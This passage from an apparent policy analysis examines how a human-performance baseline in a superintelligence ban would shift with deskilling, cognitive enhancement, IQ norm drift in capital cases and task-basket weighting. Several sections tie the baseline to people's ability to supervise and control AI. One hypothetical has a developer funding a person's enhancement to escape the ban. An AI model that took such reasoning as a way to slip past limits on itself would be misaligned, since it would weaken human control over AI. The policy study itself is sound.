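### Studies that find people learning from AI

In a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues (2026), 133 patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, reports that AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. The lawyers then did a task without AI, and those who had used it earlier outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal. The gain was concentrated among senior lawyers, and juniors showed none on average. However, *When the Scaffold Stays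 On* (Yao, 2026) notes that juniors who had used AI were more likely to do either well or badly than juniors who had not.

In a randomised study of about 100 law students, described in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, AI improved the students' summaries of legal materials by 50 to 70 per cent. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that they still benefited after losing access to it. Yao also cites a study of call-centre workers who handled chats faster when their AI assistant broke down than they had before they ever used it. They may have learned from the assistant, although they had also gained experience in the meantime. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the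 study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

Yao attributes such mixed results to whether AI replaces a learner's practice or supports it. This explanation fits the Turkish pupils, who lost nothing when the chatbot gave hints, and the engineers who asked AI to explain concepts. It also makes future drift hard to predict, because developers and schools could change how people use AI.

### How each baseline would move

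The percentages in these studies can't be used directly in a formula for a ban. Each describes one skill, often measured minutes after people used AI, while a baseline combines many skills and many people. Suppose each new worker scores 17 per cent below the person they replace, the same gap as between the Turkish pupils and their classmates, and a fortieth of the workforce is replaced each year. The average would then fall by about 0.4 per cent a year. After ten years, a human score of 60 would fall to roughly 57.5, and a threshold set 10 per cent above the human score would fall from 66 to 63.2.

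If experienced people lost skill as quickly as the Polish doctors seem to have done, the threshold would fall much faster. A 21 per cent loss, the relative size of the Polish decline, would lower it to about 52. Nothing suggests that people will lose a fifth of every skill in the basket, but the two calculations show how much the threshold depends on whether AI weakens existing skills or only hinders new learners.

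Under a moving unassisted baseline, either fall would extend the ban to more systems, including some that had not changed. A fixed-date baseline would stay at 66, but the gap between lawful AI and living people could widen. In the first section's example, people score 60 in 2026 and 54 in 2031. A system scoring 65 is lawful under the fixed baseline in both years, even though its lead over people grows from 8 to 20 per cent.

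An assisted baseline can move in either direction. Let a be the share of questions that a tool answers correctly and c the share of its mistakes that users catch and correct. Ignoring correct answers that users wrongly change, their score is

a + (1 − a) × c

If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time and users catch half of its mistakes, they score 90 per cent. Suppose the next version is right 85 per cent of the time, but users have become less able or willing to check it and catch only a fifth of its mistakes. They would then score 88 per cent, so the baseline would fall even though the tool had improved. If they still caught half, they would score 92.5 per cent.

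The mammogram experiment showed that even specialists have difficulty catching errors. But people who lose confidence in their own judgement may stop overruling a tool that is better than they are. The doctors in Goh's trial scored far below GPT-4 alone, so less confident doctors who copied it more often might have scored higher. Deskilling would then raise the assisted baseline, and therefore the threshold, while leaving people less able to supervise AI.

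### The best performers and the average

A baseline set by the best performer may be less likely to fall than one set by the average. The best score falls only if the top person gets worse and nobody else reaches her old score, whereas the average can fall because of people far below the top. Suppose five lawyers all score 60 before they start using AI. Two learn from it and rise to 75, two stop practising and fall to 50, and one stays at 60. The average rises from 60 to 62, and the best score rises from 60 to 75. If the two who stopped practising had fallen to 30 instead, the average would have dropped to 54, but the best score would still be 75.

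Yao provides some evidence about top performers. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Since he couldn't observe their AI use, he inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use went with rating gains that were about 18 points smaller, or 6 per cent of the average gain. He found no significant slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person.

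The elite contests select people who can still program alone, so they would exclude anyone whose skills had declined badly. Codeforces ratings also compare users with one another, so they would stay the same if every programmer lost the same amount of skill. They therefore could not serve as a human baseline for a statute.

The best chess players have also been steadier than the rest. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. In colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors with high detection rates improved faster at working without AI after their clinic introduced it, while those with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons.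 The Polish doctors were also experienced and seem to have got worse, though experienced doctors aren't necessarily among the best.

Today's top experts learned their skills before these tools existed. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that they did so by working through cases unaided and making mistakes. A response in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that the loss of such practice could reach the top of science, medicine and law, because future leaders in those fields would never have had it. If so, a best-performer baseline could hold steady for decades and then fall as the older experts retired. The existing studies are far too short to test this.

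### Whether the ban should become stricter

People who support a moving unassisted baseline can argue that a ban should tighten as people come to depend on AI. If the purpose is to keep AI under human control, the baseline should reflect the abilities of the people supervising it at the time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who had used AI did worse than the others, most of all at finding errors, the skill they would need to check AI-written code. A system that a competent supervisor could handle in 2026 may be beyond her less practised successor in 2036. Similarly, a town may lower the speed limit when a school opens beside a road, although the cars are no more dangerous than before.

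A developer can reply that it has no control over how other people use AI and should not face prison because they stopped practising. A falling threshold could also be unfair between companies. If one company's chatbot gives pupils all the answers and weakens their skills, the threshold falls equally for a rival whose chatbot gives only hints. Each developer would bear only a small part of the harm its product did to the baseline, so it would have little reason to redesign the product. The speed-limit comparison doesn't answer this objection, because the town isn't blaming drivers for the school and can warn them with a sign. A published threshold would give developers the same warning, but it would not stop one company's product from causing another's to be restricted.

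Evidence that people are losing skills supports lowering the threshold to ban more systems only for tasks that test the skills people need to supervise or resist AI. If programmers can no longer recognise dangerous code, the public is less safe, whoever caused the decline. But a lower threshold protects nobody if people forget how to do long division and can still check a calculator's answer. A moving baseline that covered the whole task basket would lower the threshold in both cases. Even for tasks that test control over AI, a government might do better to train supervisors than to ban more systems.

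## Cognitive enhancement and long-run changes in test scores

Unassisted scores can rise as well as fall. Intelligence test scores rose for most of the twentieth century without help from AI, and some researchers hope to raise human ability further with drugs, brain implants or genetic selection. Under a moving unassisted baseline, any such gain would raise the threshold and make more capable systems lawful, while a fixed-date baseline would leave the threshold unchanged.

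Bostrom and Sandberg's *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) and Bostrom's *Smart Policy* (2011) define cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities, including attention, understanding and memory, by improving "internal or external information processing systems". The external systems include notebooks and software, so a statute that compared AI with "unenhanced humans" in this sense would exclude almost everyone who can read. Erler and Müller define enhancement more narrowly, as raising someone's functioning above normal or giving them an ability that other people lack. A drug that brought a student's poor memory up to the average could be an enhancement under the broad definition but not the narrow one. A drafter who wants to include or exclude enhanced people would do better to name the methods than to rely on the word "enhanced".

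### Stimulant drugs

Students and professionals sometimes take prescription stimulants to work better, although the measured benefits are small. *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials of single doses. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit disorder sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, improved it by 0.12, and dexamphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the first two gains would be about 3 and 2 points. But most trials used short tests of memory or attention, so the drugs may do less for complicated work.

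In *Not So Smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a harder task: choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. With any of the three drugs, the volunteers worked longer and tried more combinations than with a placebo, but their knapsacks were worth less. In a 2017 chess trial by Franke and colleagues, players who had taken methylphenidate or modafinil thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. Their results improved only when the researchers excluded those games. Whether a stimulant raises the human baseline may therefore depend on how much time the testers allow.

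Ordinary schooling raises test scores at least as much as stimulants do. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Nobody proposes excluding graduates from a human baseline, and the effect of stimulants seems too small to justify much effort to exclude people who take them.

### Brain implants

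A brain-computer interface records brain activity and uses it to control a machine. Some use a headset, while others need surgery to place electrodes in or on the brain, which gives clearer signals but is riskier. Nearly all the implants in human trials aim to restore an ability lost to illness or injury.

Card and colleagues (2024) gave a man with motor neurone disease a brain implant that turned his attempts to speak into text. It identified 97.5 per cent of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. This was a great improvement for a man strangers could no longer understand, but people usually speak at around 150 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, in which people with paralysis control computers by thought. Including people who use such implants would probably not raise the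 human baseline on a timed test.

Other implants also stimulate the brain. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded patterns of activity in the memory centres of epilepsy patients and played them back as electrical pulses, which improved the patients' recall of images by about a third. This is closer to enhancement, but many people with epilepsy already have memory problems, and the result doesn't show what the same pulses would do for a healthy person. Erler and Müller note that Musk hopes implants will eventually produce "superhuman intelligence", but that it is much less clear how they would do so.

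### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos but can implant only one or two. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and estimate how the child would score on a trait that many genes influence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much parents could raise their child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted score.

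Their calculation starts from how much embryos of the same parents differ. If additive genetic differences account for half the variation in IQ, and half of those differences occur between siblings, the standard deviation among the embryos is

15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points

On average, the best of two embryos is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Multiplying these numbers by 7.5 gives the largest possible gain, which assumes that the laboratory predicts the genetic differences perfectly. If the prediction is imperfect, the gain is multiplied by r, the correlation between the predicted and true genetic values. The last column uses an r of 0.3 as an example.

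| Embryos to choose from | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if r is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.3 points |

Few couples have even ten healthy embryos. Shulman and Bostrom also considered a future technique for making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would let a laboratory repeat the selection over several generations before any child was born. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add at most about 65 points.

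Actual predictions are far from perfect. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that, with the genetic predictors of the time, the top-scoring embryo would average only about 2.5 IQ points more than its siblings. Companies have since claimed more. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that one American firm, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective customers that selection could add more than six points, and was charging up to $50,000 to screen 100 embryos. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said the same year that clinics should not yet offer this kind of screening for any trait or disease. Some of a predictor's apparent accuracy comes from differences between families, such as income, which don't help anyone choose between siblings. Predictors also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original research, and nobody can check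 a claim about adult IQ until the children have grown up.

That delay limits the effect on a ban. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 will not be an adult until 2045 or later. If a tenth of the children born in a year had been selected as embryos and each gained the full 11.5 points, the average for that year's children would rise by 1.15 points. The adult average would rise more slowly.

### A person whose implant runs an AI model

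Suppose a future implant sends each question its wearer reads to a language model, then returns the answer as words she hears in her head. She could sit in a supervised test centre with no phone or computer and score as well as the model. Her lawyer might argue, citing the extended mind thesis, that the implant is as much a part of her as her memory.

For the purposes of a ban, a person with an AI model implanted in her head should count as assisted. If that model were the system under test, the comparison would be circular, as it is whenever people can use the system they are being compared with, regardless of where the device sits in the body.

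A more useful test is whether the enhancement could answer the question while its user was asleep. An implant running a language model could, but a stimulant could not.

| Person in the test centre | Could the device answer alone? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Has taken methylphenidate | No | Unassisted |
| Was selected as an embryo | No device | Unassisted |
| Wears a headset that beeps when her attention drifts | No | Unassisted |
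| Has an implant that turns attempted speech into text | No, unless it also suggests content | Usually unassisted |
| Has an implant that sends questions to a language model | Yes | Assisted |

The speech implant is the difficult case because it uses AI. Card and colleagues' system interpreted the brain signals with a neural network and used language models to choose the most likely words. A rule that banned all AI from the test room would leave this man unable to answer. But if the software became good enough to finish his sentences, a tester could no longer tell which ideas were his. The regulator could let him use a somewhat slower version that spelled out words without predicting the next one.

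### Whether one enhanced person raises the baseline

A single enhanced person barely changes a baseline that uses an average. If 999 people score 60 and one scores 120, the average is 60.06. However, the Statement on Superintelligence refers to AI that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, and one person can change the result of that comparison.

Suppose a regulator uses 100 tasks and treats 95 or more as "essentially all". A system significantly outperforms everyone alive on 98, so the ban applies. If one person then has an operation that brings her close to the system on four of those tasks, the count falls to 94 and the ban no longer applies, even if she does very badly on the other 96. A developer could pay for the operation, and Elon Musk already owns companies that make implants and AI models.

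Modest enhancement would also raise the top scores more than the average. Suppose again that a tenth of children gain 11.5 points and that their scores are as spread out as everyone else's. They would be more than nine times as likely as other children to have an IQ above 145, and would make up about half of everyone at that level, even though the average would barely change. Enhancement would therefore raise a best-performer baseline most, although that baseline seemed the least likely to fall through loss of skill. Using a high percentile instead, such as the score that only one person in a thousand exceeds, would prevent a single operation from making a system legal, but widespread selection would still raise the baseline.

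### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on superintelligence. They suggest using the time to make some people more intelligent, in the hope that these people could work out how to build superintelligence safely. On the figures above, this would take a long time, because drugs and implants do little so far and people selected as embryos would not begin research careers until around the middle of the century.

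If the plan worked, a moving unassisted baseline would loosen the ban. In the earlier example, people score 60 and the ban applies above 66. If enhancement raised everyone's score by a fifth, to 72, the threshold would rise to 79.2 and a system scoring 75 would become legal. Under a fixed-date baseline, that system would stay illegal until the legislature decided otherwise.

A supporter of the plan could welcome this. If the danger lies in AI's advantage over its supervisors, more intelligent supervisors can safely handle more capable systems, and the legal threshold would rise without waiting for a divided legislature to act. The loosening would also be modest. A threshold of 79.2 would still prohibit a system scoring 500, which is closer to the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

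Under a moving baseline, the threshold would rise as soon as enhanced people took the test, but they might need decades to learn how to control a superintelligence, or might find that they couldn't. They could also be better at building dangerous systems, and they might not choose to work for the regulator. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only with scientific consensus and public support, and a rise in test scores doesn't guarantee either. Someone who wants to enhance people before anyone builds superintelligence should therefore prefer a fixed-date baseline, and let the enhanced researchers persuade a legislature to raise it.

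### How IQ tests depend on their date

Courts have already had to deal with a human baseline that changes over time. An IQ score measures how someone performed relative to other people, as Justice Samuel Alito explained in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). To set the scale, a publisher gives a new test to a large sample that resembles the national population, then converts the raw scores so that the average in each age group is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The publisher usually keeps these conversion tables, called norms, for a decade or more, until the next edition.

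If a population's scores rise after a test is normed, the old norms overstate the IQ of anyone who takes it later. Suppose the original sample averaged 80 marks, with a standard deviation of 15. Someone who gets 54 marks is 26 below the average and has an IQ of 74. If the average rises to 84.5 over the next fifteen years, a score of 54 marks is then 30.5 below the average, and new norms would give an IQ of 69.5.

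Psychologists call the rise in raw scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. Trahan and colleagues (2014) combined the available studies and estimated a rise of 2.3 points a decade, or 2.9 on the modern editions of the best-known tests. The usual correction therefore subtracts 0.3 points for each year since the publisher set the norms:

corrected score = score − 0.3 × age of the norms in years

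A score of 74 on norms that are 15 years old becomes 74 − 4.5 = 69.5. Researchers have proposed longer schooling, better nutrition and health, and greater familiarity with tests as causes of the rise in scores. A steady rise of 3 points a decade would add up to 30 points in a century, more than any drug or implant has achieved. The average person of a century ago would then have an IQ of about 70 on today's norms. Few people believe that half of that generation had an intellectual disability, so a higher test score may not always mean greater ability.

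In some countries, the rise has stopped or reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian men's military test scores rose for those born up to the mid-1970s, then fell for those born later. They saw the same pattern among brothers, which suggests that the cause was a changing environment rather than a change in which families were having children. Dworak and colleagues (2023) found that American adults' scores fell between 2006 and 2018 in verbal and matrix reasoning, but rose on a test of mentally rotating shapes. Their participants were volunteers on a website, so some of the change could reflect who took part. *Intellectual Competence & the Death Penalty*, a blog about testing, lists a newer analysis of the Norwegian scores that examines measurement invariance, or whether the test measured the same ability in each generation. If it did not, outdated questions could have caused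 part of a rise or fall.

These reversals began long before ChatGPT, so AI did not start them. Even without chatbots, a moving unassisted baseline would have risen in some decades and fallen in others.

### Old norms in death-penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Court left the states to decide who qualifies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains. Alabama, for example, requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulty with everyday life, and evidence that both began before age 18. Correcting a score of 74 for norms that are 15 years old might therefore spare a prisoner from execution.

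The Court has ruled on a different kind of error, the standard error of measurement, which describes how much a person's score would vary from one sitting to another. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a prisoner had seven scores between 71 and 80, and Florida refused to consider other evidence because none was 70 or below. The Court ruled that states must allow for the standard error. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it treated a score of 74 as a range from 69 to 79. Because the range included 70, the Texas court had to consider how the man coped with everyday life.

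Since those rulings, a prisoner who scores 74 can usually get his other evidence heard even without a Flynn correction. The correction now matters more for somewhat higher scores. In *Ferguson v. Commissioner*, an Alabama case that a federal appeals court decided in 2023, Ferguson had scored 77. According to *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard*, the two adjustments together gave a range of 69.4 to 78.4, centered about three points below his score. Without that three-point reduction, the range would have started at about 72.5, above the cutoff. Ferguson still lost, because the court found no evidence of low intellectual functioning in his childhood.

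Judges disagree about whether to correct test scores for the Flynn effect. Byron Black, a Tennessee prisoner, asked for reductions for both the Flynn effect and measurement error. In the Sixth Circuit's *Byron Black v. Wayne Carpenter* (2017), the judges agreed that his childhood scores would be above 70 even with both reductions. Two of them also discussed whether courts should make the Flynn correction in general. Chief Judge Cole refused to join that part of the opinion because he considered it unnecessary, and he pointed out that earlier courts had regarded the effect as important. In *Ledford v. Warden*, a Georgia case summarised by Midpage, a prisoner also argued for adjusted scores, but the appeals court accepted his results of 77 and 79 and found that he was not disabled.

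Black's case also shows how a court can change a human reference without a change in the statute. Tennessee law required a "functional intelligence quotient" of 70 or below. In 2004 the state's supreme court read this as a strict limit with no allowance for error. In 2011, although the statute's wording about IQ was the same, the court overruled itself and let experts testify that a test score overstated or understated a person's functional IQ.

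Psychologists disagree too. *Adjusting IQ Scores for the Flynn Effect* (Hagan et al., 2008) concluded that adjusting individual scores was not standard practice in the profession. A 2011 article (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research*) argued that scores based on obsolete norms are invalid unless adjusted, and that using them unadjusted may breach professional standards. Both could be right, since most clinicians can avoid the problem by using a recent test, while a court may have to rely on one that a prisoner took at school 40 years ago.

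The best argument for correcting scores is that the cutoff of 70 represents a position in the population, two standard deviations below the average, and about 2.3 per cent of people fall below it. On norms that are 15 years out of date, a score of 70 is equivalent to 65.5 on current norms, and only about 1.1 per cent of people score lower than that. Old norms would therefore cut the protected group by about half, only because the publisher had not yet updated them. The argument against a standard deduction is that 3 points a decade is an average for whole populations, and an individual prisoner's score may not have benefited by that amount. The reversal makes such a deduction harder to defend. If scores had been falling by 2 points a decade, someone who got 69 on norms 15 years old would have a corrected score of 72, and a prosecutor could use the correction to seek an execution.

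In 2022 lawyers for a Florida prisoner asked the Supreme Court whether refusing to correct for old norms violates the Constitution (Shepherd and Shakoor's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court has never decided that question, though it had another chance to discuss it in Hamm's case. That case concerned Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner with scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A trial judge considered measurement error and evidence about his daily life and found that he had an intellectual disability, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court took the case to consider how judges should combine several scores, but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without answering that question, so Smith will not face execution. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution* that the justices split five to four.

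None of the opinions discusses the Flynn effect, although it could matter a great deal to someone with Smith's scores, which had a median of 74. The opinions do not give the age of the tests' norms, but if all five tests had used norms 15 years old, the corrected median would be 69.5. Alito, dissenting, listed three acceptable ways to combine scores, including the median, and complained that without such rules these cases would become "battles of experts". Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that experts disagree about the methods and that no state requires a particular formula. The trial judge in Smith's case had said that the outcome largely depended on which expert she believed.

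### What the capital cases suggest for a ban

A ban on superintelligence with no reference date could produce the same disagreements. In both settings, a law compares someone or something with a changing population without specifying the year, and the choice of year can decide a criminal case. Two judges could accept identical test results and disagree about the outcome, as the Tennessee court disagreed with its own earlier decision. A legislature could prevent much of this by stating how old the human scores may be, whether to adjust them, and how to combine several tests of the same system.

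*Hall* also suggests treating a score as a range. If a system scores 67 with an error of 3 points either way, and the threshold is 66, its true score could be on either side of the threshold. In Alabama and Tennessee, a prisoner only has to prove his disability on the balance of probabilities, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was over the threshold. A result this close should therefore usually lead to an acquittal.

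A regulator would avoid some of the difficulty that courts face. Courts need a correction formula because they often rely on a test the prisoner took as a child, and nobody can repeat it. A regulator can run the AI system again and, under a moving baseline, test more people. The regulator also needs only the population's average, so the objection that an average trend may not fit an individual would not apply.

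The IQ scale would make a poor human baseline. Each new edition of a test sets the average back to 100, so a regulator who looked only at the average would never see a rise or fall in people's ability. If people lost the equivalent of 6 points, an unchanged AI system that had scored 145 would score 151 on the new norms, and the regulator could not tell from the score whether the system had improved or people had declined. To find out, the regulator would have to keep the raw marks and repeat some of the old questions.

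The Supreme Court protects people with intellectual disabilities from execution partly because they are less able to control their impulses and foresee consequences. A person's self-control does not get worse when other people get better at puzzles, which is a reason to measure that person's abilities against a fixed standard. Control over an AI system depends more directly on the gap between its abilities and those of the people supervising it, so a moving baseline is easier to justify in a ban on superintelligence than in a capital case. But this justification applies only to harms that people's abilities can help prevent, not to fixed dangers such as those of biological weapons.

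The direction of the change also determines who benefits. When scores are rising, correcting old norms helps a prisoner, and updating a human baseline helps a developer by raising the threshold. When scores are falling, the same adjustments hurt both. Defendants and prosecutors will therefore each argue for the date that helps their case, given the trend.

Human scores also change slowly compared with AI. In the first section's example, loss of skill lowers the threshold from 66 to 59.4 in five years, which is faster than any national change in IQ. A developer whose systems improved by 20 per cent a year would go from 59.4 to 66 in about seven months. For new systems, the date chosen for measuring unassisted people would therefore shift the start of the ban by months, unless enhancement starts to produce much larger gains. The effect would last longer for an old system that nobody is improving.

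## What price indexes show about fixed and updated references

A human baseline depends on how well people score on a basket of tasks and on how much weight each task gets. When people change the work they do, a regulator has to keep the old weights or adopt new ones, and that choice can affect the result far more than a slow drift in unassisted ability. Statisticians who measure inflation have faced the same problem for more than a century, because shoppers change what they buy.

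A price index measures how far prices in general have risen or fallen since a chosen date. To calculate one, statisticians choose a basket of goods, with a quantity of each, and compare what the basket costs on two dates. They include quantities because a simple average of price changes would give salt the same weight as rent, and a household hardly notices if salt doubles in price but struggles if rent rises by 10 per cent.

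### Four ways to weight a basket

Suppose a household buys 10 kg of beef a month at $10 a kilo and 10 kg of chicken at $5. A year later beef costs $15 and chicken still costs $5, so the household buys 4 kg of beef and 18 kg of chicken. The Laspeyres index, named after a German economist of the nineteenth century, uses the old quantities:

L = Σ(p₁ × q₀) / Σ(p₀ × q₀) = (15 × 10 + 5 × 10) / (10 × 10 + 5 × 10) = 200/150 = 1.33

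Here p is a price, q is a quantity, 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates, and Σ means adding up over all the goods. The Paasche index uses the current quantities:

P = Σ(p₁ × q₁) / Σ(p₀ × q₁) = (15 × 4 + 5 × 18) / (10 × 4 + 5 × 18) = 150/130 = 1.15

Prices have risen by 33 per cent on one formula and 15 per cent on the other. The Fisher index is a compromise, the square root of L × P, which comes to 1.24. A chained index compares each year with the year before, using recent quantities, and multiplies the results:

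index after n years = (year 0 to 1) × (year 1 to 2) × … × (year n − 1 to n)

The Laspeyres index overstates the harm to this household, which avoided some of the extra cost by eating chicken. Economists call this substitution bias. The Paasche index understates the harm because it doesn't account for the beef the household would have preferred.

In the 1990s errors of this kind became expensive for the American government, which raises Social Security pensions each year in line with its Consumer Price Index (CPI). If the index overstates inflation, pensions grow too fast. The Senate Finance Committee appointed the Boskin Commission, five economists led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to investigate, and printed its final report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996). The commission traced both the strength and the weakness of the CPI to its fixed basket,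 which is simple but becomes less representative as people respond to new prices and products. It recommended lowering the annual increase in the index by 1.1 percentage points. An error of that size compounds to about 24 per cent over twenty years. Substitution accounted for 0.4 of the 1.1 points, and new products and changes in quality for 0.6.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the CPI, improved its formulas, but most of the bias remained. GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a 2000 report from the congressional watchdog, gives the former commissioners' estimates of the remaining bias as 0.73 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The commissioners attributed most of it to new products and changes in quality. Updating the weights more often doesn't fix either problem, and a regulator who updated a task basket would face both.

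### The same system under old and new weights

Suppose a law prohibits any AI system whose average score, weighted by each task's share of people's work, is above 2. A system scores three times the human level on task A and 0.8 times the human level on task B. On the reference date, task A made up 80 per cent of people's work and task B 20 per cent, but by the time of the test the shares have swapped.

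| Weights | Calculation | Average | Result if the bar is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 80% A, 20% B | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 2.56 | Prohibited |
| New: 20% A, 80% B | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 1.24 | Lawful |

The system becomes lawful once task A's share falls below about 55 per cent, even though neither the system nor the people have become better or worse at anything. A compromise like Fisher's index, the square root of 2.56 × 1.24, gives 1.78, so the system is lawful under that measure too.

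The kind of average matters too. Suppose "three times" means three times as fast. Under the old weights, ten hours of human work consist of eight hours of A and two of B. The system needs 2.67 hours for A and 2.5 for B, a total of 5.17, so it completes the basket only 1.94 times as fast as people do. It would be lawful even with the old weights. A statute with a numerical threshold needs to specify the formula as well as the basket.

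### Why work moves towards what AI does badly

The swap in the example is exaggerated, but its direction is realistic. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects of technology on work. Automation displaces people from tasks that machines can do, while new tasks in which people have an advantage bring them back into work. After automation, people therefore spend more of their time on tasks that machines do badly.

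Changes in cost shift the weights in the same direction. Suppose a company needs one unit of A and one unit of B for each product, and pays $8 for A and $2 for B, so that A is 80 per cent of the cost. If AI cuts the price of A to 50 cents, A's share falls to 20 per cent, even though the company uses as much of it as before. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. He observed that live concerts become relatively expensive as other industries become more productive, because a string quartet still needs four players.

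Sometimes a product's weight rises when its price falls. If the price of software halved and companies bought four times as much, they would spend twice as much on it. But this depends on how much more people want, and for many kinds of work, such as preparing tax returns, they want little more at any price.

An updated basket can keep showing a human lead while AI takes over one occupation after another. The problem is worst if the regulator weights tasks by the hours people still spend on them, because any task people have handed over completely then has a weight of zero. A system could do 90 per cent of the work people did in 2026 better than any human and still fall short of the human baseline, because the basket would contain only the other 10 per cent and whatever work people had taken up since.

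Whether this result is wrong depends on the purpose of the law. If a ban exists to prevent dangerous abilities, the fixed basket gives the better answer, because the system's ability at task A is as dangerous as before. A household that switches to chicken has reduced its exposure to the price of beef, but a programmer who retrains as a nurse has not made the AI that replaced her any less able to break into a bank. If the purpose were to protect people's livelihoods, the updated basket would be the better guide, because the work people do now would matter more.

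### Quality, new products and chain drift

When a new phone costs 10 per cent more than last year's model but has a better camera, part of the increase is for the camera. An index that ignores this overstates inflation. Similarly, a comparison between AI and people that ignores quality can overstate the AI's performance. If a lawyer drafts five contracts a day and a system drafts fifty, the system seems to work at ten times the human level. If only ten of its contracts are as good as the lawyer's, its output of comparable work is twice hers. Statisticians can estimate how much buyers pay for a better camera, but a regulator would need expert graders to judge the contracts.

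New products enter a price index late. GAO explains that a new product's price often falls soon after launch, and an index that doesn't yet include the product misses the fall. The CPI did not include mobile phones until 1998, about fifteen years after they went on sale in the United States. New kinds of work would enter a task basket late too, because somebody has to notice them, write a test and recruit people to take it. If new tasks tend to favour people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest, the delay would overstate AI's lead. But some new tasks may be ones that only AI can do, and those would have no human score for comparison.

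A chained index has a fault of its own, known as chain drift. If prices fall and then return to where they started, the index may not return with them. The same can happen with human scores. Suppose two tasks count equally, and people's score on one of them halves in the first year and recovers in the second, while the other stays the same. The two links are

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

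and their product is 1.125. The human baseline has risen by 12.5 per cent although people score exactly what they did at the start, and a threshold of 66 would have become 74.25. The error shrinks quickly with the size of the swing. A dip of 5 per cent followed by a recovery adds less than 0.1 per cent, so chain drift would be a minor nuisance unless scores fluctuated widely or for a long time. A regulator could detect it by comparing people directly with the reference date every few years.

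### Where the parallel with prices fails

Ability is harder to measure than prices. A statistician can read the price of beef on a label and learn from household surveys how much people buy, but a tester has to recruit people, persuade them to try, and run the system in conditions that bring out its best performance. Shops also have no reason to display a price they don't charge, while a developer whose system could be banned has a strong reason to want a low score.

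Spending is a natural way to weight the goods in a price index, because it reflects what matters to buyers. There is no comparable market measure of how much each skill adds to the danger from AI. If a basket of skills were weighted by pay, designing pathogens would get almost no weight, because very few people earn a living from it. Yet it is one of the most important abilities for a ban to cover.

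Prices also have a true zero, so $30 is three times $10. A person who answers 90 per cent of exam questions correctly is not clearly three times as able as one who answers 30 per cent, because the remaining questions may be much harder. Ratios like those in the two-task example make sense only for quantities such as time taken or the amount of finished work of a given quality. A regulator could change the ratio between two ordinary test scores just by adding a few easy questions that everyone gets right.

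### A basket frozen in 2020

Forecasters of AI have had to choose a basket as well. In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years. To calculate the percentages, he weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, defines the weight as

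weight of a task = pay that people earned while doing it / all the pay that people earned

If people earned $2 trillion for writing out of $40 trillion in total, writing would have a weight of 5 per cent. The tasks include the mental parts of manual jobs, such as deciding how to fix a plumbing leak.

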